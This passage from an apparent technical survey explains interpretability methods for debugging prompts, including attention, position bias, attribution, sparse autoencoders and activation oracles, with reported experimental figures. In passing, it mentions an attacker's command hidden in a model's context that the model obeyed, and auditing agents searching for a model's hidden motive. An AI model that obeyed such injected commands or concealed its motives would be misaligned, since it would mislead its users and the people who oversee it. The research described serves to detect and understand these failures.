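where c_h is the cluster of head h's pattern, H is the number of heads, and g is a set of decision trees fitted to completions already marked right or wrong. The code models were three sizes of StarCoder2, from 3 to 15 billion parameters, with 720 to 1,920 heads. The task was to complete Java code in a context of 256 tokens.

Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would score 50%. On completions held back from training, the classifier scored 55% to 60% for variable names and for text strings, and just over 70% for predicting the end of a line with the largest model. Most of the predictive signal came from a few attention heads, which differed from task to task.

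Even 70% accuracy would be of limited use if failures are rare. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 completions wrong, and the classifier is right about 70% of the wrong completions and 70% of the correct ones. It would flag 70 wrong completions but also 270 correct ones, so only about one warning in five would be right. A tool would also have to predict failures better than the probability the model assigns to its own answer, which is much easier to obtain.

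Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, looked for a link between attention and success in world action models, which control robots by predicting both the coming video and the robot's movements. These models often ignore the instruction and repeat what they learned to do in a similar scene. For each scene, Ji and colleagues identified the words that set one instruction apart from the others, such as "red" where another instruction has "green", and calculated

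attention mass = average over layers, heads and image patches of Σ_{t∈D} a_t

D is the set of distinguishing tokens, and a_t is the weight that a patch of the camera image gives to token t. The robot attempted each of 24 instructions 20 times, with two versions of the OpenWAM model. The rank correlation between this attention measure and the robot's success rate was −0.010, with a 95% interval from −0.250 to 0.212.

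Training the model to follow instructions did not change the attention mass in a consistent direction either. One round of training raised the success rate from 11% to 48% and left the mass almost unchanged. Longer training on more data lowered the mass by 21%. A different method, on another set of tasks, raised the success rate from 5% to 65% and increased the mass by 17%. Training did consistently raise the share of attention to the distinguishing words that came from image patches showing the right object. But this share did not predict success on individual instructions either (correlation −0.021).

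A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the instructed object from the activations, did somewhat better. The odds of success were about three times as high when the probe's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Ji and colleagues warn that so few observations cannot rule out a link with attention, and that averaging could hide an effect in particular heads. They also did not test the effect of changing attention directly, so the lack of correlation does not show that changing it would be useless. The result also does not carry over easily to chatbots, because these robot models divide attention only among the words of the instruction and a token for the robot's own position, whereas a language model divides it among the whole prompt and the response.

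### Position in long prompts

An instruction's position in a prompt is easier to change than the amount of attention it gets. The best-known finding on position comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023). When GPT-3.5 answered questions from a set of documents, its accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points if the relevant document was in the middle.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 documents and newer models. They placed the relevant document at five different positions and measured

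spread = accuracy at the best position − accuracy at the worst position

In English, the spread was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. With 500 questions at each position, 2.1 points is about ten questions. Most models still did slightly better at the beginning and end than in the middle. Reasoning before the answer reduced the differences further in the two DeepSeek models tested, but without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4 had a spread of 6.2 points in Arabic.

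However, the other 19 documents were random passages, which are easy to tell apart from the right one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, used harder surroundings. They placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of other text and measured

drop = accuracy in the middle − accuracy at the end

When the prompt also contained solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash got 96% right with the task last and 8% with it in the middle. Three of the four newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stayed within 6 points of their accuracy with the task last. But when the other problems were unsolved, all four lost 16 to 56 points. Ordinary prose around the task made little difference to most of the older models, and the researchers did not report that condition for the newer ones.

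When the surrounding problems are unsolved, position may not fully explain the errors, because the model may answer one of the other questions in the prompt. Among the older models, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the real task was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Labeling the real task clearly might therefore help as much as moving it.

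The effect also varies with the task. *MGAL* (2026), a test of long-document reading, found that accuracy was lowest in the middle when models had to work with words or paragraphs, but highest there when they had to fill in a missing sentence. According to earlier work cited in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), the effect can become marginal in practical search systems because the same bias affects both misleading and relevant passages.

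*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) traces the weakness to the architecture. Its mathematical model shows that a deep transformer passes on less from the middle of a text even before training, and in its experiment this dip deepened over the first 100 training steps. The small spreads in Li and colleagues' test suggest that full training can compensate for most of the dip, at least when the right document is easy to recognise.

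*Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes a 2024 method whose developers attributed models' weak use of information in the middle of a text to attention weights that are high at both ends and low in between. They moved a fixed dummy passage through every position and recorded how much attention it received. A debugger could use the same baseline. A ban in the middle of a long prompt may receive little attention because any text there would, so only a weight well below that of the dummy passage at the same position would suggest that the low attention was specific to the ban.

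### Cause or side effect

Suppose a prompt asks for an ornate style but bans commas, and a tool finds that attention to the word "commas" is low whenever the model writes a comma. Low attention may have kept the ban from affecting the output, in which case making the ban more prominent should help. Or the style request may draw attention away from the ban and separately make commas more likely, so that extra attention to the ban would change little. The low attention could also result from the failure, because the model may attend more to its own text and less to the prompt once it has written a long sentence full of commas.

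Timing can help separate these explanations, but neither study of instruction following used it. *When Thinking Fails* averages attention over the whole answer, including the part after the model breaks a rule. Qi and colleagues found the largest gap late in the response, when the model may already have made the calculation mistake. A more informative measurement would stop just before the first forbidden comma or wrong number.

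Testing a prompt edit can show that it works without showing why. At 8,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues added a second copy of the task at the end of the prompt, and all nine models came within 4 points of their accuracy when the task appeared only at the end. Putting both copies in the middle usually helped less. But a copy at the end makes the task more recent, more frequent and more noticeable, so the result does not isolate the role of attention. A prompt writer can still find and use the edit without access to the model's internals.

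Katzy and colleagues also switched off heads that had mattered most to their classifier. In the end-of-line task, this increased the number of correct completions by up to 271 out of 2,000 for the largest model. Switching off too many heads made every correct completion wrong. Some of these heads evidently affect the output, but switching off a head removes everything it passes on, so the experiment does not show whether attention to any particular word was too low or too high. To test that, researchers have to raise or lower the attention to that word while leaving the prompt unchanged.

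## Attribution tests: which words of the prompt drove the output

Attribution gives each part of a prompt a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output, which can be a whole response, a sentence or a single comma. Unlike attention weights, which describe one step of the computation, attribution covers all the steps between a word and the output. Removal methods delete words and measure how the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each word. Relevance propagation works backwards through the layers to divide the output's score among the words.

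### Removing parts of the prompt

The simplest removal method is leave-one-out, which You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, define as

score of part i = f(x) − f(x without part i)

Here x is the prompt and f is a measure of the output, such as the logit of the comma. If removing the ban on commas leaves the logit unchanged, the ban had no effect. If removing it raises the logit, the score is negative, which means the ban made the comma less likely but not by enough to prevent it. Scoring each part takes a separate run of the model, so scoring every token of a 12,000-token prompt takes 12,000 runs.

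Leave-one-out also underestimates the effect of repeated instructions. Suppose a prompt states the ban on commas twice, and the probability of a comma is 0.10 with both copies, 0.12 with one and 0.90 with neither. Deleting either copy raises the probability by only 0.02, so each looks useless, although deleting both raises it by 0.80.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many parts at a time. Their method scores the sentences of the context, meaning the documents or other text that a model should use in its answer:

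1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make 32 versions of it, each of which keeps every sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, measure the probability p that the model would give its original response.
4. Fit a linear formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

v₁ is 1 if a version keeps the first sentence and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for all d sentences. The weights w are the scores, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. As a result, 32 versions can be enough even for a long text, which in one example had 98 sentences.

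For the repeated ban, a plain linear fit would give each copy a weight of about −2.2, half of their joint effect. The fit correctly credits both copies but wrongly predicts that deleting only one would have an effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such errors when many sentences hold the same information, and suggest testing the fit on a few extra deletions.

Deleting words can also change the meaning of what remains. If "not" is deleted, "You are not allowed to use any commas" becomes permission. A sentence in the prompt can also affect the output indirectly, through text the model has already written. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second statement may depend on the first rather than directly on the source text. Similarly, a model that has already written one comma may write the next because of its own earlier text, and deleting the ban would then show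 little effect on the second comma.

One test of ContextCite deletes the highest-scoring sentences and measures how much less probable the response becomes. On three tasks and two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite matched or beat gradients, average attention and leave-one-out. Average attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. When an attacker had hidden a command in the context and the model obeyed it, ContextCite gave that command the highest score more than 95% of the time.

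ContextCite needs the model's probabilities but not its activations, so it is closer to black-box testing than to a neural debugger. Its main drawback is that it takes 32 runs of the model for each response, though these can happen in parallel.

A 2025 successor called AT2 avoids most of these runs by using attention. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show why averaging over heads works badly. They asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a player's shortest field goal in an American football game. One head attended to the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. AT2 therefore learns how much to rely on each head:

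score of part i = Σ_h θ_h · a_h(i)

Here a_h(i) is the attention that head h gives to part i, averaged over the tokens of the output, and θ_h is the learned weight of that head. The training data consist of real deletions, 32 for each of 2,000 examples, which take about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring an output takes less than half the time of a single run. After about 2,000 outputs, the total compute, including training, is lower than that of ContextCite at 32 runs per output.

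AT2 predicted the effect of deletions about as well as methods that perform many deletions for each output, even on a Phi model where average attention failed. So attention weights contain usable information about influence, but finding out which heads to trust requires deletion experiments. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to regions of an image, but takes its training examples only from correct answers. A debugger would have to check that weights learned this way still work when the model fails.

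### Gradients

A token's gradient states how fast the output changes with small changes to its embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the token before the first layer. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compare two ways to turn it into a score for token t:

gradient norm = ‖∇ℓ‖

gradient × input = ∇ℓ · x_t

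Here x_t is the token's embedding, ℓ is the logit to explain, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of ℓ with respect to x_t. The norm measures the gradient's size. The second formula takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding.

Suppose the embedding of "commas" is (2, 1) and the gradient of the comma's logit with respect to that embedding is (−0.5, 0.2). The gradient's L2 norm is 0.54, and gradient × input is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.2 = −0.8. The norm shows only that the logit is sensitive to the word, whereas the negative product suggests that the word lowers the logit. A prompt writer needs to know the direction because a word that makes the error more likely needs a different edit from one that reduces it too little.

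Both scores require one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients for all tokens at once, so they are fast enough for an interactive tool. But gradients describe the effect of small changes, and deleting or rewording an instruction is a large change. If an instruction has already pushed a logit about as low as it will go, changing the instruction slightly may do nothing, even though deleting it would raise the logit a lot.

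### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the logit as an amount to share out. It starts at the last layer and passes the amount back, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed. For a layer that only multiplies and adds, the rule is

R_i = Σ_j (z_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

Here z_i is the value of unit i, w_ij is the weight connecting it to unit j in the next layer, z_j is the total that unit j received, and R_j is the relevance already assigned to j. For example, if unit j received 3 from one unit and −1 from another, its total is 2. If its relevance is also 2, the first unit gets a relevance of 3 and the second gets −1. These add up to 2, so passing relevance back preserves the total.

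Attention is harder because it multiplies an attention weight by a value, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit for a product. One version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and gives all the credit to the value. Another, AttnLRP, gives half to each and traces the attention weight's half back through softmax to the queries and keys, so it can also credit a word for changing where a head attends. If "Shakespearean" draws attention away from the ban on commas, CP-LRP leaves that effect out.

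The halving rule, which splits a product equally between its two factors, gives scores that depend on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues demonstrate with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

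Arras and colleagues show that both versions of LRP can run as a modified form of gradient × input, so they need about as many passes as the gradient methods.

| Method | Cost of explaining one output | What it reads from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One run per part of the prompt | Logits or probabilities |
| ContextCite | About 32 runs | Probabilities |
| AT2 | Less than one run, after training worth 64,000 runs | Attention weights |
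| Gradient norm, gradient × input | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients |
| CP-LRP, AttnLRP | One forward and one backward pass | Activations and modified gradients |

### How faithful the scores are

Arras and colleagues compared the fast methods on sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. A model that correctly chooses "are" over "is" should have relied on the subject, so they checked whether one of the two highest-scoring tokens was part of the subject. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP passed this check in 88% of cases, CP-LRP in 69%, gradient × input in 37% and the gradient norm in 28%. Random scores would pass in about 24%.

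The ranking differed for other models. On the small version of GPT-2, CP-LRP did slightly better than AttnLRP, and on the smaller of two BERT models, the gradient norm tied with AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain these differences. They also evaluated the methods only on correct predictions, whereas debugging a prompt requires explaining wrong ones.

You et al. instead checked how well the scores matched leave-one-out. In a BERT model that judges short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP but only 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. But leave-one-out is an imperfect standard too. When they removed words from the longer reviews in order of score, both versions of LRP separated important from unimportant words better than leave-one-out did. Long reviews often make the same point several times, so deleting one word at a time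 may understate each word's importance, as with the repeated ban.

No method is the most faithful for every model. A prompt writer can check a particular attribution map by deleting the words it shades darkest and rerunning the prompt. If the output stays the same, the map probably overstated those words' influence, or other words in the prompt have the same effect.

### Sequence Salience

Sequence Salience, Google's tool for prompt debugging, shades text by the gradient norm or gradient × input, which Tenney and colleagues chose because both are fast. A debugging session goes as follows:

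1. The user enters a prompt, and the model generates a response.
2. The user selects the part of the response to explain, such as one sentence.
3. The tool calculates a score for every earlier token, including the model's own earlier output.
4. It adds up the scores by word, sentence, line or paragraph, and shades the text accordingly.
5. The user edits the prompt, and the tool generates a new response and a new map.

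Users can also type in the response they wanted and ask which parts of the prompt would support it. This may reveal an instruction that needs strengthening.

Adding up the token scores in each passage makes the scores for a long prompt easier to read, but favours long passages. With the gradient norm, which is never negative, a 30-token sentence with 0.1 per token totals 3, while a three-token rule with 0.5 per token totals only 1.5. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but report that it did not seem to be a major problem in their examples.

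In the first example, a developer wants a model to recommend dishes from a restaurant menu. The prompt contains three worked examples, all for a customer who dislikes onions and garlic. In the second worked example, the analysis of onion soup is "It has cooked onions in it, which you don't like", but the recommendation is "You have to try it". The developer then tests the prompt with a customer who likes cheese and can't eat eggs. The model correctly notes that quiche Lorraine contains eggs, but still calls it "worth trying".

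When the developer selects this recommendation, the map darkly shades the analysis of the onion soup. The error is in the next line, where the worked example recommends the soup anyway. The map helps the developer locate the right part of the prompt, but the developer still has to read the text there to find the mistake. The developer corrects the example and reruns the prompt, though Tenney and colleagues do not report the new response.

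Next, the developer adds two general rules, including one to give clear advice about dietary restrictions. The model now answers "Not suitable for you", and the map shows strong influence from the new rule and from the model's own analysis. But the developer had made two changes by then, so the published example doesn't show whether correcting the onion soup alone would have been enough.

The other example is a mathematics problem with a series of intermediate questions and answers. The model picks the right numbers but calculates the wrong result. The map is spread evenly over all the earlier answers, so the developer suspects that the calculation notes are distracting the model and deletes them. In the new map, the numbers needed stand out much more. The answer is still wrong, and the developer concludes that the model is bad at arithmetic and may need a calculator.

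A prompt with a clearer map is therefore not necessarily better. The failed edit was still useful, because it made distraction a less likely cause of the error and lack of ability a more likely one. But the developer could have learned this from the wrong answer without looking at the second map.

Tenney and colleagues ran both demonstrations themselves, on Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The demonstrations don't measure how often the tool leads to a successful edit or how long developers would have needed without it. Tenney and colleagues also state that most salience methods do not causally predict what a model will do. In the later test by Arras and colleagues, the gradient norm did only slightly better than chance on Llama-3.2-1B, though they did not test Gemma.

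### Explaining a wrong token against a right one

Explaining the comma's logit alone would highlight everything that makes any ordinary word or punctuation mark likely at that point. The contrastive method of Tan and colleagues explains the difference between two tokens instead:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token) = h · (u_wrong − u_right)

Here h is the last layer's activation at the position where the model predicts the token, and each u is one token's column of the unembedding matrix. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out in Δℓ. Tan and colleagues then apply AttnLRP to Δℓ. Words with positive relevance push the output toward the wrong token, and words with negative relevance push it toward the right one.

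They collected failures from four common tests:

| Test | Task | Model | Failures | Usable token pairs | Average prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 tokens |
| GAIA2 | Agent tasks in a simulated environment | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 tokens |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 tokens |
| EvalPlus | Programming | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 tokens |

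Most of the excluded failures on IFEval and GAIA2 had no single replacement token that would lead to a correct response. On EvalPlus, 43% of failures had no identifiable first wrong token. The method also requires Δℓ > 1, so that the preference for the wrong token is clear.

This selection favours failures that are easy to repair. If changing one token rescues the response, the model was able to complete the task from there. Failures caused by a lack of ability or by many small errors are more likely to be excluded, so the results are probably not typical of failures in general.

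Two people examined each map and judged whether it revealed the fault. For IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the map of the prompt and response was enough in most cases, but many MATH errors remained unexplained. In one problem, the model had to continue (1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4 with a "1" but wrote "0". The words of the prompt can't explain this error, because it arises in the calculation. An appendix covers 57 usable cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, and in 34 of them the map alone was enough. But the percentages in the table imply about 145 such cases.

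The most common pattern on all four tests was underweighting, in which relevant words had too little influence. Of 20 IFEval cases, the researchers classified 70% as underweighting, 5% as overweighting (irrelevant words had too much influence), and 25% as both.

An EvalPlus case illustrates overweighting. The prompt asks for a function that lists the even digits between two numbers, a and b, and one of its examples gives the larger number first. A correct program has to start from the smaller number, but Qwen3-0.6B's program started from a. The map showed a strong influence from "(a" in the first line of the code. This influence was much weaker in the larger Qwen3-8B. A writer might respond by stating in the prompt that a can be larger than b.

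These categories depend heavily on human judgment. The two annotators agreed on the pattern in only 39% of 18 IFEval cases before they discussed their definitions, and in 83% of 24 EvalPlus cases afterwards. The categories are also somewhat circular. Δℓ is positive in every failure, which means the influences for the wrong token outweigh those against it, so an observer can nearly always blame too much influence for the token or too little against it. The particular word that the map highlights is more useful to a prompt writer than the category.

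Even that can be ambiguous, as the comma case shows. The main analysis classifies it as underweighting because "commas" lacked the negative relevance in Qwen3-0.6B that it had in Qwen3-4B. But in an appendix that compares methods, AttnLRP gives high importance to "commas" and "not allowed" in the same prompt. Both could be true if the relevance was large but positive, so that naming commas made a comma more likely, as happened with some of Rana's forbidden words. The two readings call for opposite edits, so a tool has to show the direction of a word's influence as well as its strength.

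Tan and colleagues also gave the failed IFEval cases to larger models. Most of the wrong preferences disappeared, and the relevance of the instructions changed from zero or slightly positive to clearly negative. Where the larger models still failed, the relevance hardly changed. The scores roughly add up to Δℓ, so their total must fall when the model prefers the right token. The change in the instructions' relevance is more informative, because the improvement could have come entirely from other parts of the text.

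### When the map is not enough

Another IFEval prompt asks for two names for a new tonic, in double angle brackets such as `<<American Tonic>>`. It then adds "First repeat the request above word for word" and asks for the answer after that. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly, but then began to copy the instruction about repeating, writing "First" when it should have started its answer with `<<`. The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for `<<`, which makes "First" about 190 times as likely.

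The map showed strong influences on both sides. "First" in the prompt favoured the error, while `<<` and "brackets" opposed it. To find out how the error won, Tan and colleagues built an attribution graph, with a node for every token position at every layer. They calculated the link from node i to a node j in a later layer as

link = Σ_k h_i,k · ∂(h_j · g_j) / ∂h_i,k

Here h_i and h_j are the activations at the two nodes, k runs over the entries of h_i, and g_j is the gradient of Δℓ at node j, held fixed. This is gradient × input again, with node j in place of the output. Each node would normally need its own backward pass, but the researchers process several copies of the text together. For 252 tokens, eight copies cut the time from 1.26 to 0.14 seconds. Circuit tracing with learned features can show finer detail but needs an additional trained network for each model.

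In the graph, the influences of "First" and `<<` grew at a similar rate in the early layers. At layer 16, the influence of `<<` rose from 6.7 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First". But "First" made large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23, while `<<` made them only at layers 22 and 24, and the model wrongly output "First". The correct continuation was therefore well represented in the model, but "First" overtook it in the later layers.

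This rules out the explanation that the model overlooked the brackets, but it doesn't lead to a better edit than reading the response does. A reader can see that the model copied one sentence too many, and can edit the prompt to mark exactly where the text to repeat begins and ends.

A graph can also suggest causes other than the prompt's wording. In one MATH case, most of the relevance came from the marker at the start of the text and very little from the reasoning before the error. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a bias built into the model, in which case rewording the problem is unlikely to help. But start markers often collect a large share of relevance because they are usually attention sinks. The heatmaps leave such markers out when scaling the colours, so a user who sees only the heatmap would miss this possible cause.

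The researchers also looked for types of failure in the shapes of 23 graphs. They found no clearly separate groups, so a tool can't yet identify the type of failure from a graph's shape.

### From masked words to a new prompt

In the appendix that compares methods, Tan and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring words drove the errors. They took 60 failures from the four tests and masked the top-ranked tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

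| Method | Tokens masked on average | Failures in which the prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

In the comma case, the gradient method put the most weight on words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both versions of LRP gave more weight to the ban. The averages also suggest that LRP identifies influential words better than gradients do. But the comparison doesn't include removing randomly chosen words, so it doesn't show how easily these predictions change when any two tokens are missing, especially in a prompt of about 54 tokens.

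Tan and colleagues suggest that writers use the maps to choose what to revise, but the study tested no rewritten prompts. To pass its test, the prediction only had to move away from the wrong token. The new token didn't have to be right, and the rest of the response didn't have to meet the user's request. Masking "Shakespearean" might well prevent the comma, but the user wanted a Shakespearean style. And if the fault is that the ban has too little influence, masking other words doesn't show how to increase it.

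The experiments with ContextCite and AT2 come closer to testing an edit. A model answered a question from a long context, then answered it again with only the highest-scoring parts of that context. Pruning with ContextCite improved Llama-3-8B's answers on two sets of questions. On one of them, HotpotQA, pruning with AT2 helped more than pruning based on 32 deletions per answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had often found the right sentences at first but misread them because of the irrelevant text around them. Pruning keeps the parts behind the first answer, so it can't help when the model relied on the wrong sentences.

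This is evidence that attribution can lead to a better prompt, but only when the edit is deleting irrelevant documents, which is safe as long as the answer remains in the text. Deleting an instruction is riskier because it usually states something the user wants, so a writer has to reword, move or combine instructions instead. An attribution score for the existing words doesn't predict how a new wording will perform.

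Tenney and colleagues rewrote prompts using attribution maps, but they didn't compare the results with edits made without the maps. Such a comparison would also have to count the computation each approach uses. ContextCite needs 32 runs of the model to explain one response. Those runs could instead test 32 different rewrites, one of which might fix the prompt without any explanation. Gradient methods and LRP need much less computation, so they are more likely to be worth the effort, but they require access to the model's internals. They also have to identify the right words often enough to save the writer several attempts.

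## Activation reading: what the model represented while processing the prompt

An attribution map can show that the word "commas" influenced an output, but not how the model interpreted the word. Methods that read activations try to show this by translating the numbers at one layer and token position into tokens, labelled features or whole sentences. For the Japan itinerary, a reading might show whether the ban on commas was absent at the position before the comma or was represented there as a rule about the list of cities only.

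Readings are hard to check because nobody has a complete list of what an activation contains. A concept can also be present in an activation without having any effect, so finding it does not establish that later layers use it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) makes this point about every method of this kind.

### Reading an activation as tokens

The simplest reader is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It needs no training, because it treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it had come out of the last layer:

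1. Run the model on the prompt and save the activation h at a chosen layer and position.
2. Rescale h with the normalisation step that the model applies after its last layer.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U to get the logits.
4. List the k tokens with the highest logits.

As a formula, this is

readout = top_k(W_U · norm(h))

Benz and colleagues used this method when they found "Cape" and then "South" in the late layers of GPT2-XL.

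A prompt writer would see a short list of tokens for each layer and could check at which layer the comma first ranks above "and". If "and" led until the late layers, that would suggest something outweighed the ban. But a single token can't express a prohibition, so a comma near the top of the list might mean either that the model is about to write one or that the text must not contain any. The lists from early layers are often meaningless because activations there don't yet have the form that the unembedding matrix was trained to decode.

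Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens (2026), corrects for the difference in form. As *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains, it multiplies the activation by one more matrix before the usual steps:

readout = top_k(W_U · norm(J h))

J measures how much a small change in each entry of the chosen layer's activation changes each entry of the last layer's activation, averaged over many texts and positions. The readout lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, whether as the next token or later. For questions that take two steps to answer, it can reveal an intermediate concept that the answer leaves out.

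Several newer lenses are designed to remove noise from that average. The R-lens calculates J with layer-wise relevance propagation, according to the notes on *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. The J++ lens, described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, also sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each cluster, and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readouts. In their preliminary results, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. All three lenses still produce single tokens, so none of them solves the problem of the forbidden comma.

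### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, describes an activation with a larger vocabulary of its own. In a common version, it calculates

a = TopK(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · a + b_dec

The first line turns the activation h into a list of many thousands of feature strengths and sets all but the K largest to zero. The second line adds up the directions of the remaining features to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b until ĥ is close to h. A person or a language model then labels each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

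Just before the comma, a prompt writer might see "archaic English" at a strength of 6.0, "lists of places" at 3.5 and "punctuation" at 0.4. This would suggest that little information about the ban had reached that position. However, the "punctuation" feature doesn't show whether punctuation is allowed, and the SAE may have no feature for a ban. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe such gaps in coverage as unpredictable.

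In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. One test was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. Probes that could use only a few SAE features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team then deprioritized SAEs. In December, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving practical problems directly.

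Other tests have mostly had similar results. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) criticised earlier work for judging SAEs by measures with unclear practical relevance. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) found that SAE features were no better than plain neurons at locating the variables a model computes with. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026) looked for a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separates things the model knows about from things it doesn't. The best feature scored 0.814, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while two simple probes scored 0.887 and 0.859. The differences were not statistically significant, and the study concludes that SAEs add interpretability, not better classification.

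Individual MLP neurons may offer some of that interpretability without the extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by the texts that activate them and by what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

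Someone debugging an unexplained failure often doesn't know what to look for, and a probe can only find what its maker chose in advance. The negative results therefore don't settle whether SAEs can help with prompts. More relevant evidence comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who had auditing agents search for a model's hidden motive. SAEs gave the agents features for single habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes, but not for the motive behind those habits.

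### Asking a model to read an activation

Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets a description in words from the model itself:

1. Run the failing prompt and save the activation just before the comma.
2. Write a second prompt that invites a description, such as a few names that are each followed by a short explanation, with a placeholder as the last name.
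3. Run the model on the second prompt, but overwrite the activation at the placeholder with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue the text, and treat the continuation as the reading.

This gives a prompt writer a phrase instead of a list of tokens. But the phrase depends on the second prompt as well as on the activation, and the model can complete the second prompt from general knowledge. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, models can put activations into words to some extent without training, but do so much better with training.

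An activation oracle is a model with that training. It receives an activation and a question about it, such as "Which punctuation marks must this text avoid?" Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the formula for inserting the activation h. After the oracle's second layer, the activation r at a placeholder becomes

r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

Here ‖r‖ is the length of r, so the oracle rescales h to the length of r before adding it. The training questions all have known answers and cover system prompts that the oracle can't see, yes-or-no classifications, and the tokens just before or after the activation.

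Direct questions suit debugging, but an oracle can use them to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question raised or lowered their oracles' scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about a memorable brand name. *building better activation oracles* reports various problems that limit oracles as ready-made tools, and its changes to their training improved their ability only marginally.

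Asking an activation oracle the same question repeatedly helps show which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compared six measures of confidence, and the best was the share of repeated samples that gave the most common answer. On Qwen3-8B, this share differed from the oracle's actual accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on average, compared with 25.5 for the probability the oracle assigned to its answer.

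The *Oracle Lens* for Qwen3.6-27B returns short phrases instead of answers to a specific question. *What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) tested it on faulty code that the model had read without being asked to look for errors. The test used the activation at the end of the file and subtracted the score for a correct version of the same code. The readings described the dangerous condition at a net rate of 0.40 for bugs that crash a program and 0 for bugs that produce a wrong value. False alarms occurred at a rate of only 0.005, so a prompt writer could put some trust in a reading that names a fault in the prompt's code, but a reading that names none is little evidence that the code is correct.

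### How a natural language autoencoder works

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), released in May 2026, avoid this requirement by checking each description against the activation itself. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study.

The activation verbalizer (AV) writes the description, called an explanation. Its prompt contains an instruction to write four or five short pieces of text about a vector, along with a special token. The activation, scaled by a constant, replaces that token's embedding. The AV does not receive the original prompt.

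The activation reconstructor (AR) is meant to reverse this step. It is a copy of the model cut off after the layer the activation came from. It processes the explanation, and a learned linear map turns the AR's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between an activation h and the estimate made from its explanation z:

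L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

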